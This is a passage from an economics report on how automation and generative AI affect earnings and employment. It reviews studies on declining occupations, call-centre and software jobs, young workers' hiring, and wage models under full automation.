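Unemployment and retraining account for even less of the loss in this bottom third, only about 22 per cent of their missing working time. They spent an average of 63 more days registered as unemployed and ten more days in state retraining than similar people in stable occupations, counting those who never enrolled. The country spends heavily on moving workers into new jobs, but ten extra days of retraining is not much help to people who lost more than a year's work.

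### Losing pay in a growing occupation

Workers can also lose when a new technology increases demand for their occupation. In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to sort the tasks of each American occupation into routine and non-routine ones, then compared the task descriptions with the text of important patents. They treated a patent as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks, as a patent for automatic payment in car parks does for parking attendants. They treated it as labour-augmenting, meaning that it makes workers more productive, if it resembled the non-routine tasks, as a system for estimating building costs does for architects.

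They linked these measures to social security earnings records from about 1980 to 2016. Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving patents earned 2.2 to 2.9 per cent less over the next five years than workers with median exposure. More than half of this loss came from a greater chance of changing employer and taking a large pay cut. The loss was about the same for workers of different ages and pay levels, and for those with and without degrees.

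By contrast, total pay in occupations exposed to labour-augmenting patents rose by about 9 per cent over ten years, nearly all of it because employers took on more people. This is a success by the standard of the transformation argument, but incumbents' earnings fell by 1 to 1.7 per cent over five years. Newcomers' earnings rose by 2.4 to 4.1 per cent relative to what similar incumbents had earned before. The best-paid 5 per cent of incumbents lost 4.6 per cent, while incumbents paid less than the median and workers under 35 lost nothing.

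The economists conclude that part of a worker's skill applies only to a particular generation of technology. The most experienced workers have the most of this skill, so they lose the most when a new generation arrives. An earlier version of the paper, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2019), used a single measure of exposure to technology and found that the best-paid workers lost more than twice as much as the average worker. Separating the two kinds of patent later showed that this extra loss came from the labour-augmenting kind.

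Patents are an imperfect guide because they show when an inventor obtained protection, not when employers began to use the invention. The evidence about newcomers is weaker than the rest because the records seldom show exactly when someone changed occupation. The main estimates are more reliable. Kogan and colleagues also predicted each wave of patents from earlier inventions in other fields, which a problem such as a shortage of clerks is unlikely to have prompted, and they found similar results.

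The lowest-paid lost most in Sweden, while labour-saving patents hurt Americans of all pay levels equally. Differences between the studies may explain this. The American study included only people firmly attached to paid work, so it probably left out many people like those in Sweden's lowest-paid third. It also measured losses over five or ten years, not 28. The studies also used different comparison groups. Swedes who lost out to labour-augmenting inventions would mostly have been in growing occupations, and so would have been part of the group with which the Swedish study compared workers in declining occupations. If some of the best-paid among them were losing ground, the best-paid people in declining occupations would look less badly hurt than they were.

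*Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) extends this research back to the nineteenth century by following age groups from one American census to the next. It found that exposed occupations shrank both because young people stayed away and because the number of people already in them fell, most steeply among the oldest. This makes English bootmaking, where older men mostly stayed and young men stopped entering, look less like the general rule. The study counts people in each age group, so it does not show whether the older workers found other jobs or stopped working.

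### When the old job asks for new skills

Workers who lose a job usually look first for the same kind of work, but the skills it requires may have changed by then. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured these changes using nearly all American online job advertisements, and estimated that they account for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

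Suppose a draughtsman who draws by hand loses his job, and every new vacancy for draughtsmen requires computer-aided design. His skills are still in demand, but only in a lower-paid occupation, so he moves there. Braxton and Taska find that their result comes from people who switch out of the occupations most exposed to technological change. They suggest that retraining during unemployment may help. Edin and colleagues report some evidence from Sweden that retraining programmes raise earnings.

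Job advertisements record what employers ask for, which may be more than the job needs, especially when there are many applicants. But the explanation fits the older operators and the best-paid American incumbents, whose experience was worth much less once the equipment changed.

### Slow decline and sudden layoffs

Losses are usually larger when a firm closes or dismisses many people at once. The table compares the estimates, with layoff figures from earlier research that Edin and colleagues cite.

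| Event | Average loss of earnings | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational decline, Sweden | 2–5% | 28 years |
| The same, lowest-paid third | 8–11% | 28 years |
| Mass layoffs, Sweden | 4–6% a year | 5–10 years afterwards |
| High exposure to labour-saving patents, US | 2.2–2.9% | 5 years |
| Mass layoffs, US | 7–14% a year | Several years afterwards |

The layoff studies count only people who lost their jobs, whereas the Swedish study counts everyone who was in the occupation in 1985, including those who stayed until they retired. If a third of the 1985 workers lost their jobs and earned 14 per cent less as a result, and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be under 5 per cent. So the low average does not mean that losing a job in a declining occupation is harmless.

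Most people in shrinking occupations probably never had to lose a job. An occupation that loses 25 per cent of its jobs over 32 years shrinks by 0.9 per cent a year, and one that halves shrinks by 2.1 per cent. Retirement alone can remove about 2.5 per cent a year. People also change jobs for their own reasons. Only 29 per cent of the Swedish workers were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, counting stable and declining occupations together. Employers could therefore shrink most occupations by hiring fewer people, although handloom weaving had shrunk far too fast for that.

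Hand spinning also disappeared slowly, yet women were still short of work at the end. A slow decline gives people time to adjust, but they also need other work to move into. The spinners' losses were also larger, because many poorer households had relied on spinning for a large part of their income.

Swedish workers had far more opportunities to move to other work. Real median wages in Sweden rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 65 per cent over 28 years, and average wages rose for men and women of every age group and level of schooling. Someone who earned 5 per cent less than a comparable worker could still end up much better off than in 1985. By contrast, British real wages barely rose before 1815, by one estimate.

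Sweden's welfare state also helped, though it is hard to say how much, whereas a spinner could turn only to the parish. The study measures earnings before tax and benefits, so household income probably fell by less than the figures suggest. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in a smaller, less precise American survey, where workers had much less public support. The gap between Swedish and American workers' losses after layoffs is better evidence that institutions matter, although the two countries' labour markets differ in many other ways.

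Edin and colleagues warn that future losses could be larger, because machine learning might replace occupations faster than earlier technology did and worsen job prospects elsewhere at the same time. It might also reach professionals, who have spent years acquiring skills that are worth little outside their occupation. Schmidt and colleagues predict something similar from a model in which AI takes over cognitive tasks that need little experience. In that model, demand shifts towards occupations with lower pay and less schooling, reversing the twentieth-century trend.

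### People the records leave out

The Swedish study follows people who already had a job in 1985. It leaves out a girl who left school in 1995 and would once have become a typist, so it cannot show whether she found something better or worse. It also cannot show this for anyone who saw the decline coming and chose another trade before 1985.

The economists also left out casual workers, meaning anyone who had earned less in 1985 than about three months' full-time pay at the median wage, because they wanted people with a real attachment to work. This removed about 540,000 of the 4.2 million Swedes in employment, so the study doesn't show what happened to them. Some were students with weekend jobs, but others probably fitted paid work around a household, as hand spinners had.

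People who emigrated count as earning nothing, as do people who died. A seamstress who moved to Norway and prospered would therefore appear to have lost a lot of income. The American patent study measures the logarithm of earnings over five years, which is undefined for someone who earned nothing in all five, so people who left paid work immediately and permanently probably drop out of the results. This would understate losses instead.

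Occupations that disappeared completely are the hardest to study. Hand moulders and casters, who shaped metal in foundries, had 17,000 jobs in 1984 but no entry in the American handbook by the 2018–19 edition, so Edin and colleagues recorded a fall of 100 per cent. The 12,000 metal pourers who worked beside them had been merged with sixteen other occupations into a group of over a million machine workers. The economists could only give the pourers that group's average fall of 29 per cent, even if every pourer's job had gone.

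The main estimate groups an occupation that lost 30 per cent of its jobs with one that lost them all. Raising the threshold to isolate steeper declines usually increased the estimated losses. But few occupations in the handbook vanished entirely, so the average loss of 2 to 5 per cent mostly describes people whose occupation still existed at the end.

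## 2022–2026: the occupations most exposed to AI

The earnings records in the studies of shrinking occupations end by 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI into ordinary offices. Economists call an occupation exposed if AI can help with many of its tasks, but exposure is not a forecast of job losses. None of the most exposed occupations has disappeared since ChatGPT's release. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in American payroll records that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 per cent for all occupations.

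A total like this would also have hidden the decline of handmade bootmaking, so it helps to look at individual occupations and at who is entering them.

### Call-centre agents

Of the exposed occupations, call-centre work is the closest to disappearing. Companies use chatbots to answer simple questions before a call reaches an agent, and AI assistants to help agents with the remaining calls. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) reports that AI helps agents in Davao City in the Philippines reply faster, correct their grammar and get through heavy workloads, but that they worry it will eventually replace them.

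Employers have a strong financial reason to replace call center agents with AI. A person costs $2 to $10 a call and AI would cost pennies, according to *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People still do the work because the technology is not good enough yet, according to the post. A few companies dismissed their agents and soon rehired them, and customers strongly prefer to deal with a person.

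In October 2026 *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, put the number of call-centre workers worldwide at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show lower employment than a year earlier. The fall began in rich countries, coincided with the spread of chatbots, and was steepest in the latest quarter.

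A fall of 5.3 per cent in two and a half years is still slow, at about 2 per cent a year, and employers could have achieved it just by hiring less.

Half of the workers who leave call centres in middle-income countries find similar work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent move into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher.

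Yet Philippine contact-centre and business process firms, which make up one of the largest call-centre industries, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of nearly 4 per cent, and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan. The count comes from the industry's own association and includes other office work, so it is not strictly comparable with Revelio's.

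Both figures could be right even if they did measure the same thing. The number of calls worldwide is limited because people call a company when something goes wrong, not because calling has become cheaper. But a Philippine firm can grow by taking over calls from an American one, so demand for Philippine agents can be elastic even if worldwide demand for agents is not. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that better language tools help with this shift by making it easier to hire people across borders.

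This growth can last only while there are calls left to take from elsewhere. Revelio finds that call centres in middle-income countries as a group have stalled or declined since ChatGPT appeared, although other office work there has kept growing. The Philippine industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrected an over-ambitious plan, because the old target needed growth of 9.6 per cent a year. American proposals to bring call centres home could also slow hiring, regardless of AI.

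In a study that Punongbayan cites, agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour, and the least experienced gained most. At that rate, each issue takes 13 per cent less labour. If customers got the whole saving, the formula at the start of this report gives a 7 per cent rise in employment at a demand elasticity of 1.5 and a 7 per cent fall at 0.5.

In the United States, job advertisements for customer service are about 10 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs are still above theirs, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*. Pay growth has stalled since May 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which uses payroll data updated monthly, shows noticeably fewer customer service workers aged 22 to 30 than in November 2022 but more in every older group.

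### Programmers, and how much of their work AI completes

Employment among software developers shows the same split by age. In the dashboard's October 2026 update, it fell sharply among those aged 22 to 25, fell modestly in the next-youngest groups and grew among the rest. Stanford's AI Index Report for 2026, cited in Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*, puts the fall for the youngest group at nearly 20 per cent from the 2022 peak.

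Pay has not fallen along with employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a while after ChatGPT, though the difference has since narrowed. This may only be because firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which raises the average for those who remain.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so their staff are a good guide to how close the work is to complete automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimated how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, finished research tasks without help. In October they finished an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of a model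 to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Google DeepMind gave a different measure in October 2026, saying that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

Neither figure directly measures AI's share of a job. Researchers probably give agents tasks they expect the agents to complete, so the success rate across all of a researcher's work is likely to be lower than 46 per cent. DeepMind counts a change as needing a person even if that person gave only one sentence of direction, so AI may do far more than 12 per cent of the work.

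Suppose a programmer's week consisted of thirteen three-hour tasks and agents could finish 46 per cent of them. The programmer would have about seven left, and demand for software would have to rise 85 per cent to keep everyone busy. If agents finished 95 per cent, one person could do the remaining work of twenty, and demand would have to rise twentyfold. Somebody would still hold the job in both cases, so a count like Bessen's would not record the occupation as lost. The weaving mills did find buyers for more than fifty times as much cloth, but that took most of a century.

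In practice the person would also have to check the agents' work and decide what to build. Those tasks may well grow as the agents improve, and labour per program would then fall more slowly.

### Translators and radiologists

Translators are harder to track because many are freelancers, who don't appear in payroll records of full-time employees. AI can now draft a translation of almost any ordinary text. People revise these drafts, translate literature, and take responsibility for contracts and medical documents, where mistakes can have serious consequences.

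Some machine translation does not replace human work. Brynjolfsson found about a decade ago that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 per cent, according to Fortune. Few sellers would have paid a translator for those listings. Where clients did pay, machines compete directly with translators, and correcting a machine's draft takes a translator less time per page than starting from scratch. The eBay result shows that cheaper translation can lead people to use much more of it, but not that translators get any of the extra work.

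Radiologists are the standard example of an exposed occupation that has kept growing. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because software would soon read scans better. Fortune reports that the number of American radiologists has risen by about 10 per cent in a decade. Software can flag a suspicious shadow, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and are legally responsible for the diagnosis. Hospitals are ordering more scans as the population ages, so this growth does not measure the software's effect on demand for radiologists.

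### Fewer jobs for people in their early twenties

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence that AI is changing who gets hired. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. Their sample follows the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

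Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three groups. The number in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. The same gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Nothing comparable happened among workers over 30.

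Nearly all of this reflects hiring. About nine in ten of the people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so almost everyone in that age group by then was new to it. The economists also found that young workers left exposed jobs less often than before. English bootmaking also shrank mainly because fewer people entered the trade.

They then used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of extra delegation, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Working with AI had no clear effect on young workers' employment, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth.

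Most of the missing jobs were offset by jobs in other occupations, as they were for the young women who would have become telephone operators. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only 1.9 per cent, because more of them worked in less exposed occupations, such as home health aide. The payroll records do not show whether a particular graduate who would have become a programmer is now a home health aide, or how that affected her pay.

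Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that the decline continued in July 2026. The number of young workers in exposed occupations was 3 per cent lower than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a fall.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Critics proposed other causes as soon as the first version appeared in 2025. Fortune (2026) lists several, including higher interest rates, which economists at Google favoured, and overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argues that young people are suffering because employers are neither hiring nor firing much.

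Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, first directly and then among occupations that are similar in some other way. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Occupations made comparable by | Gap in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
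| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Share of vacancies offering remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates are a poor explanation for the gap. They began rising in March 2022, so the timing fits, but the occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on earlier rate changes that mostly affected the production of goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher borrowing costs on office employers.

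Over-hiring explains part of the fall. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to its old level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Removing technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result, but it should change it noticeably if the cause were a correction in the software industry after over-hiring.

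But over-hiring could have a longer effect than this test allows. If firms hired too many people in 2021 and few of them left, they would need fewer beginners for years, even without AI. Over-hiring and AI could therefore both explain why firms kept experienced workers in exposed occupations but did not hire young ones. Over-hiring less easily explains the difference between occupations in which people delegate to AI and those in which they work alongside it.

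Education is the most serious rival explanation, because holding it constant halves the estimate from 18 points to 9. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, and something else may have gone wrong for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The economists reply that AI is best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. If so, holding education constant removes part of the effect they are trying to measure, and the true effect lies between those two figures.

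The payroll sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in that sample but about 2 in the national American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. According to the dashboard, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the strictest controls in a February 2026 update, so other causes probably explain the earlier falls.

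Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. AI probably accounts for some of the decline since 2024, but 19 per cent is better read as an upper estimate of its effect.

### Studies that find little effect

Most studies of whole workforces find no large effect from AI so far. A report by Yale's Budget Lab, summarised in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the mix of American occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in June 2026, according to Punongbayan's column.

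*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses data on which workers and employers had adopted AI, information missing from the American payroll data. Working with Denmark's statistics office, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff and accountants. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

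Earnings and hours did not change, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction by December 2024. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost people at the same rates as those that did not.

Work did change. About 17 per cent of chatbot users at workplaces with an active AI policy had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

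Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is falling in Denmark, as it is in the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard find that employers who adopted AI are not driving the Danish decline. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that AI is the cause, because firms that use AI should be the first to need fewer beginners.

| Study | Latest version | What it compares | Result for young workers |
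|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | August 2026 | US occupations with more and less exposure | 19% gap, mostly from less hiring |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | March 2026 | Danish workplaces that did and did not encourage chatbots | A fall, but no larger where employers adopted AI |
| Norwegian SciTech News | July 2026 | Norwegian workers, by three methods | A slight fall that could be due to chance |

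The Norwegian result comes from Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). In 2025, 35 per cent of Norwegian workers used generative AI, the highest share in Europe, so an effect should have been visible there early. However, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found less hiring of young people into exposed jobs in the United States and Britain since 2022.

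The Danish comparison has two weaknesses. At workplaces that gave no encouragement, tools or training, 40 per cent of workers in these occupations had used a chatbot at work anyway, so the study compares heavier with lighter use. An employer that stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work later would also count as not having adopted it. Comparing workplaces cannot detect a change that affects them all, just as the comparison of American cities could not show how the dial telephone affected wages nationally.

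The Danish data also end in December 2024, before the arrival of the agents that now finish tasks of several hours. If the American decline before 2024 mostly had causes other than AI, as the dashboard suggests, the two studies overlap for only about a year in which AI may have had a real effect, and they disagree less than their headlines imply. A Danish study with data to the end of 2026 would be a much better test.

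### Mathematicians who expect to leave

People may also turn away from an occupation before employers cut any jobs. AI systems have proved a series of famous open problems in 2026. In October, the MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

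Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the share might be higher now. But worried mathematicians had more reason to reply, and a fall in the chance from 60 per cent to 55 counts the same as a fall to zero. The survey also does not separate people who no longer want the career from those who think universities will stop offering it. Universities still need teachers, and the survey does not show that they have cut posts.

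If people act on those expectations, academic mathematics could shrink as bootmaking did, with established professors staying on and few people replacing them. This would appear late in employment figures, because a student who leaves in 2027 might not have applied for a permanent post until the 2030s.

### Who could find other work

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (number 34705), estimate who would cope best if AI did end their jobs. They score 356 occupations, which employ 96 per cent of American workers, on four things that earlier research links to recovery after a layoff:

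- savings that workers could spend quickly
- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, with more weight on occupations that official forecasts expect to grow
- how many jobs there are nearby
- how many of the workers are 55 or over, which lowers the score

Workers in the occupations most exposed to AI score better than average for adaptability. Of the 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in jobs with above-average scores, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million, about 4 per cent of the workforce, are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for adaptability. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 86 per cent of these 6.1 million are women. The largest groups among them are 2.5 million office clerks,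 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, 965,000 receptionists and information clerks, and 831,000 medical secretaries.

The scores describe people who already have jobs, whereas the payroll evidence points to people looking for one. A young applicant for a software job has few savings and little experience, even though the occupation scores well. Averages also hide large differences between people with the same job title, such as a 30-year-old programmer in San Francisco and a 56-year-old programmer who has spent a whole career at one small firm.

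A larger problem is that the evidence on recovery comes mostly from local layoffs, when related occupations were still hiring. Manning and colleagues warn that the index may be misleading if AI affects a whole cluster of similar jobs at once. In the 1990s, a bookkeeper whose firm closed could become an office clerk. Today the jobs closest to an office clerk's are secretary and receptionist, which are on the same list of 6.1 million.

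## Whether new work can keep absorbing people when machines can do every task

Spinners who took up weaving and young women who became typists instead of telephone operators went into work that machines could not yet do. If a machine could have done the new job as cheaply as a person, employers would have had little reason to hire anyone for it.

Ricardo made the same point in his letter of 1821. In a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He thinks it usually has because production could not grow without more human work. Bessen explicitly excludes complete replacement from his model of demand.

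### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Much recent work on automation builds on a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which has two opposite effects on wages. Workers have fewer tasks to do, which pushes wages down. But goods become cheaper to make, so the economy grows richer and spends more on the tasks people still do, which pushes wages up. New tasks also raise wages if people do them better than machines.

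In the simplest version, every task receives an equal share of spending, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. If that share is *S*, then

wage = *S* × output per worker.

Suppose firms automate a small fraction *d* of all tasks, and the machine does them *c* times more cheaply than people. The wage falls by the proportion *d*/*S* because people have fewer tasks, and rises by *d* × ln *c* because output grows. With the stock of machinery unchanged, wages rise only if

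ln *c* > 1/*S*.

If people do 60 per cent of tasks, automating another task raises wages only if a worker costs more than 5.3 times as much as the machine for that task. If people do only 30 per cent, the worker has to cost more than 28 times as much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers "so-so technologies", because they displace people without making the economy much richer.

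In this model, automation becomes more likely to raise wages over time. It makes machinery more profitable, so firms build more of it, and the extra output raises the value of the tasks that people still do. If firms keep adding machinery until its return falls back to its original level, any automation that saves money raises wages. This result requires that some tasks still need people, because otherwise extra machinery no longer makes human work more valuable.

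New tasks might keep machines from ever being able to do all human work, but Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt it in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. They argue that a new job recombines small mental operations that people were already performing. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can do all such operations, they can do a new job as soon as it is invented. This argument rests on an assumption about what work consists of, so it doesn't refute the historical record of new tasks, but it explains why that record might stop being a guide.

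### The working horse

Horses have already faced machines that could do nearly all their work. For most of the nineteenth century, machines increased the demand for horses. Railways brought more goods to more stations, and horses hauled them the rest of the way. Mechanical reapers needed horses to pull them. Then lorries and tractors took over the hauling and ploughing, which left horses with little to do. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960.

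In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief expected the human role in production to shrink as the horse's role in farming had after the tractor. In 1900, someone could have made a good case that horses' work would change rather than disappear, since steam power had been spreading for a century and there were more horses than ever.

A usual reply to the comparison with horses is that people own things, so they can live on rent, interest and dividends as well as wages. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) expects full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because wages are only one source of income. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Their argument is strong for people with substantial savings or a secure claim on the state, but much weaker for people with neither. A call-centre worker in Davao City,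 for example, probably owns few shares in data centres.

People can also vote, and so tax and share out what machines produce, though that depends on their keeping political influence.

Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, but this helps only while some trade still needs them. People also buy what the economy makes, but a person without wages or property has nothing to spend, and firms can sell to each other and to the owners of machines instead. Korinek says in his talk that an economy could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

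The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that after the tractor arrived, there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed.

### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

A common reply to fears about AI is that people will keep their jobs even if machines are better at everything, because computing power is limited and is best used where it is most valuable. This argument relies on comparative advantage, a principle economists normally use to explain trade between countries.

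Suppose an hour on a powerful computer can produce either drug research worth $500 or answers to 20 customer letters. A person cannot do the research but can answer four letters an hour. Each letter the computer answers costs $25 in lost research, so it is worth paying a person up to $100 an hour to answer them instead. The person therefore still has a well-paid job, even though the computer answers letters five times faster.

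Now suppose firms build so many computers that the most valuable research is already under way, and one more hour of computer time is worth only $5. A letter then costs 25 cents by computer, so a person can earn at most $1 an hour. The person still has the comparative advantage in letters and, in principle, a job, but few people could live on that wage.

Computing power is scarce now. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Supply has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculated that the chips produced over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Those agents could easily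 work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. How long the scarcity lasts depends on whether people keep finding valuable uses for computing power as fast as firms build it.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it protects wages. The principle implies that people gain by trading with machines, but not that they gain enough to buy food. He puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These figures are his own guesses, not results from a model.

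His reasoning starts from diminishing returns. In a standard model, output is *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*, where *L* is labour, *K* is machinery and buildings, and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is proportional to *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*. If AI can do everything a worker does, running more of it amounts to adding workers. If *a* is 0.6 and AI multiplies the labour supply by ten while machinery and technology stay the same, wages fall by 60 per cent, because ten times as many workers share the same factories, railways and power stations.

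If firms also multiply the machinery by ten, wages depend on whether anything else is scarce. With *b* at 0.4, wages recover fully. With *b* at 0.3 and the remaining 0.1 going to land, which nobody can multiply, wages end up 21 per cent lower, and technology has to improve by 26 per cent to restore them. Barnett expects AI to improve technology quickly enough to keep wages up for many years, possibly long after firms have widely adopted AGI. But he argues that technology cannot improve for ever while land and energy stay limited.

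In earlier centuries wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because workers who could not eat died and left fewer people competing for work. An AI system's wage could fall as far as the cost of running it, which could be much lower. Cheap labour would also make many goods cheaper, partly offsetting lower wages, but food needs land, and the owners of data centres could bid for the same land.

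### A machine that costs $30 an hour

Even without a shortage of land, a falling price for AI could push wages down quickly in any job that AI can do completely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price of DNA sequencing fell one-fourth as fast, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

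Suppose an AI system can do everything a bookkeeper does for $30 an hour. An employer will then pay a person at most $30 an hour for the same work. The first row below shows how that limit changes if the AI's cost falls 13-fold a year. The second row uses a 3.23-fold yearly fall, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites as an estimate for one mathematics test.

| Yearly fall in cost | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
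|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $30 | $2.31 | $0.18 | $0.01 |
| 3.23-fold | $30 | $9.29 | $2.88 | $0.89 |

The limit drops below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 in less than seven months at the faster rate and in about 15 months at the slower one. The bookkeeper would probably leave before then, since almost any other job would pay more, unless AI had lowered wages in those jobs too.

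The most important assumption is that the machine matches people at the whole job, which is not yet clearly true of any large occupation. If a person still has to do part of the job, cheaper machines may raise that person's pay. The example also assumes that the cost of a job falls like the cost of passing an exam. But a year of bookkeeping includes missing receipts and clients who change their minds, which makes it harder to specify than a test question with a known answer.

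It also assumes that today's quality remains good enough. *The Price of Progress* finds that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper while running the newest models gets more expensive. If competitors keep upgrading, an employer may have to buy the newest model, and the cost per hour may hardly fall. If demand for chips keeps growing faster than supply, chip owners can also charge more for an hour of computing, which offsets part of the saving from more efficient models.

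These last three assumptions affect how fast wages fall more than whether they fall. If the cost falls 3-fold a year instead of 13-fold, the result comes a year or two later.

### Wages when machines can do more and more tasks

A single occupation can lose its value this way while the rest of the economy takes in its workers. To study the whole economy, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing each requires and assume that machines automate the least demanding first. In one case, task complexity has no upper limit, so some tasks always remain for people. In the other, task complexity has a maximum because human brains are finite, and machines eventually reach it. They simulate four scenarios.

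| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise about 2% a year, nearly as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then few | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

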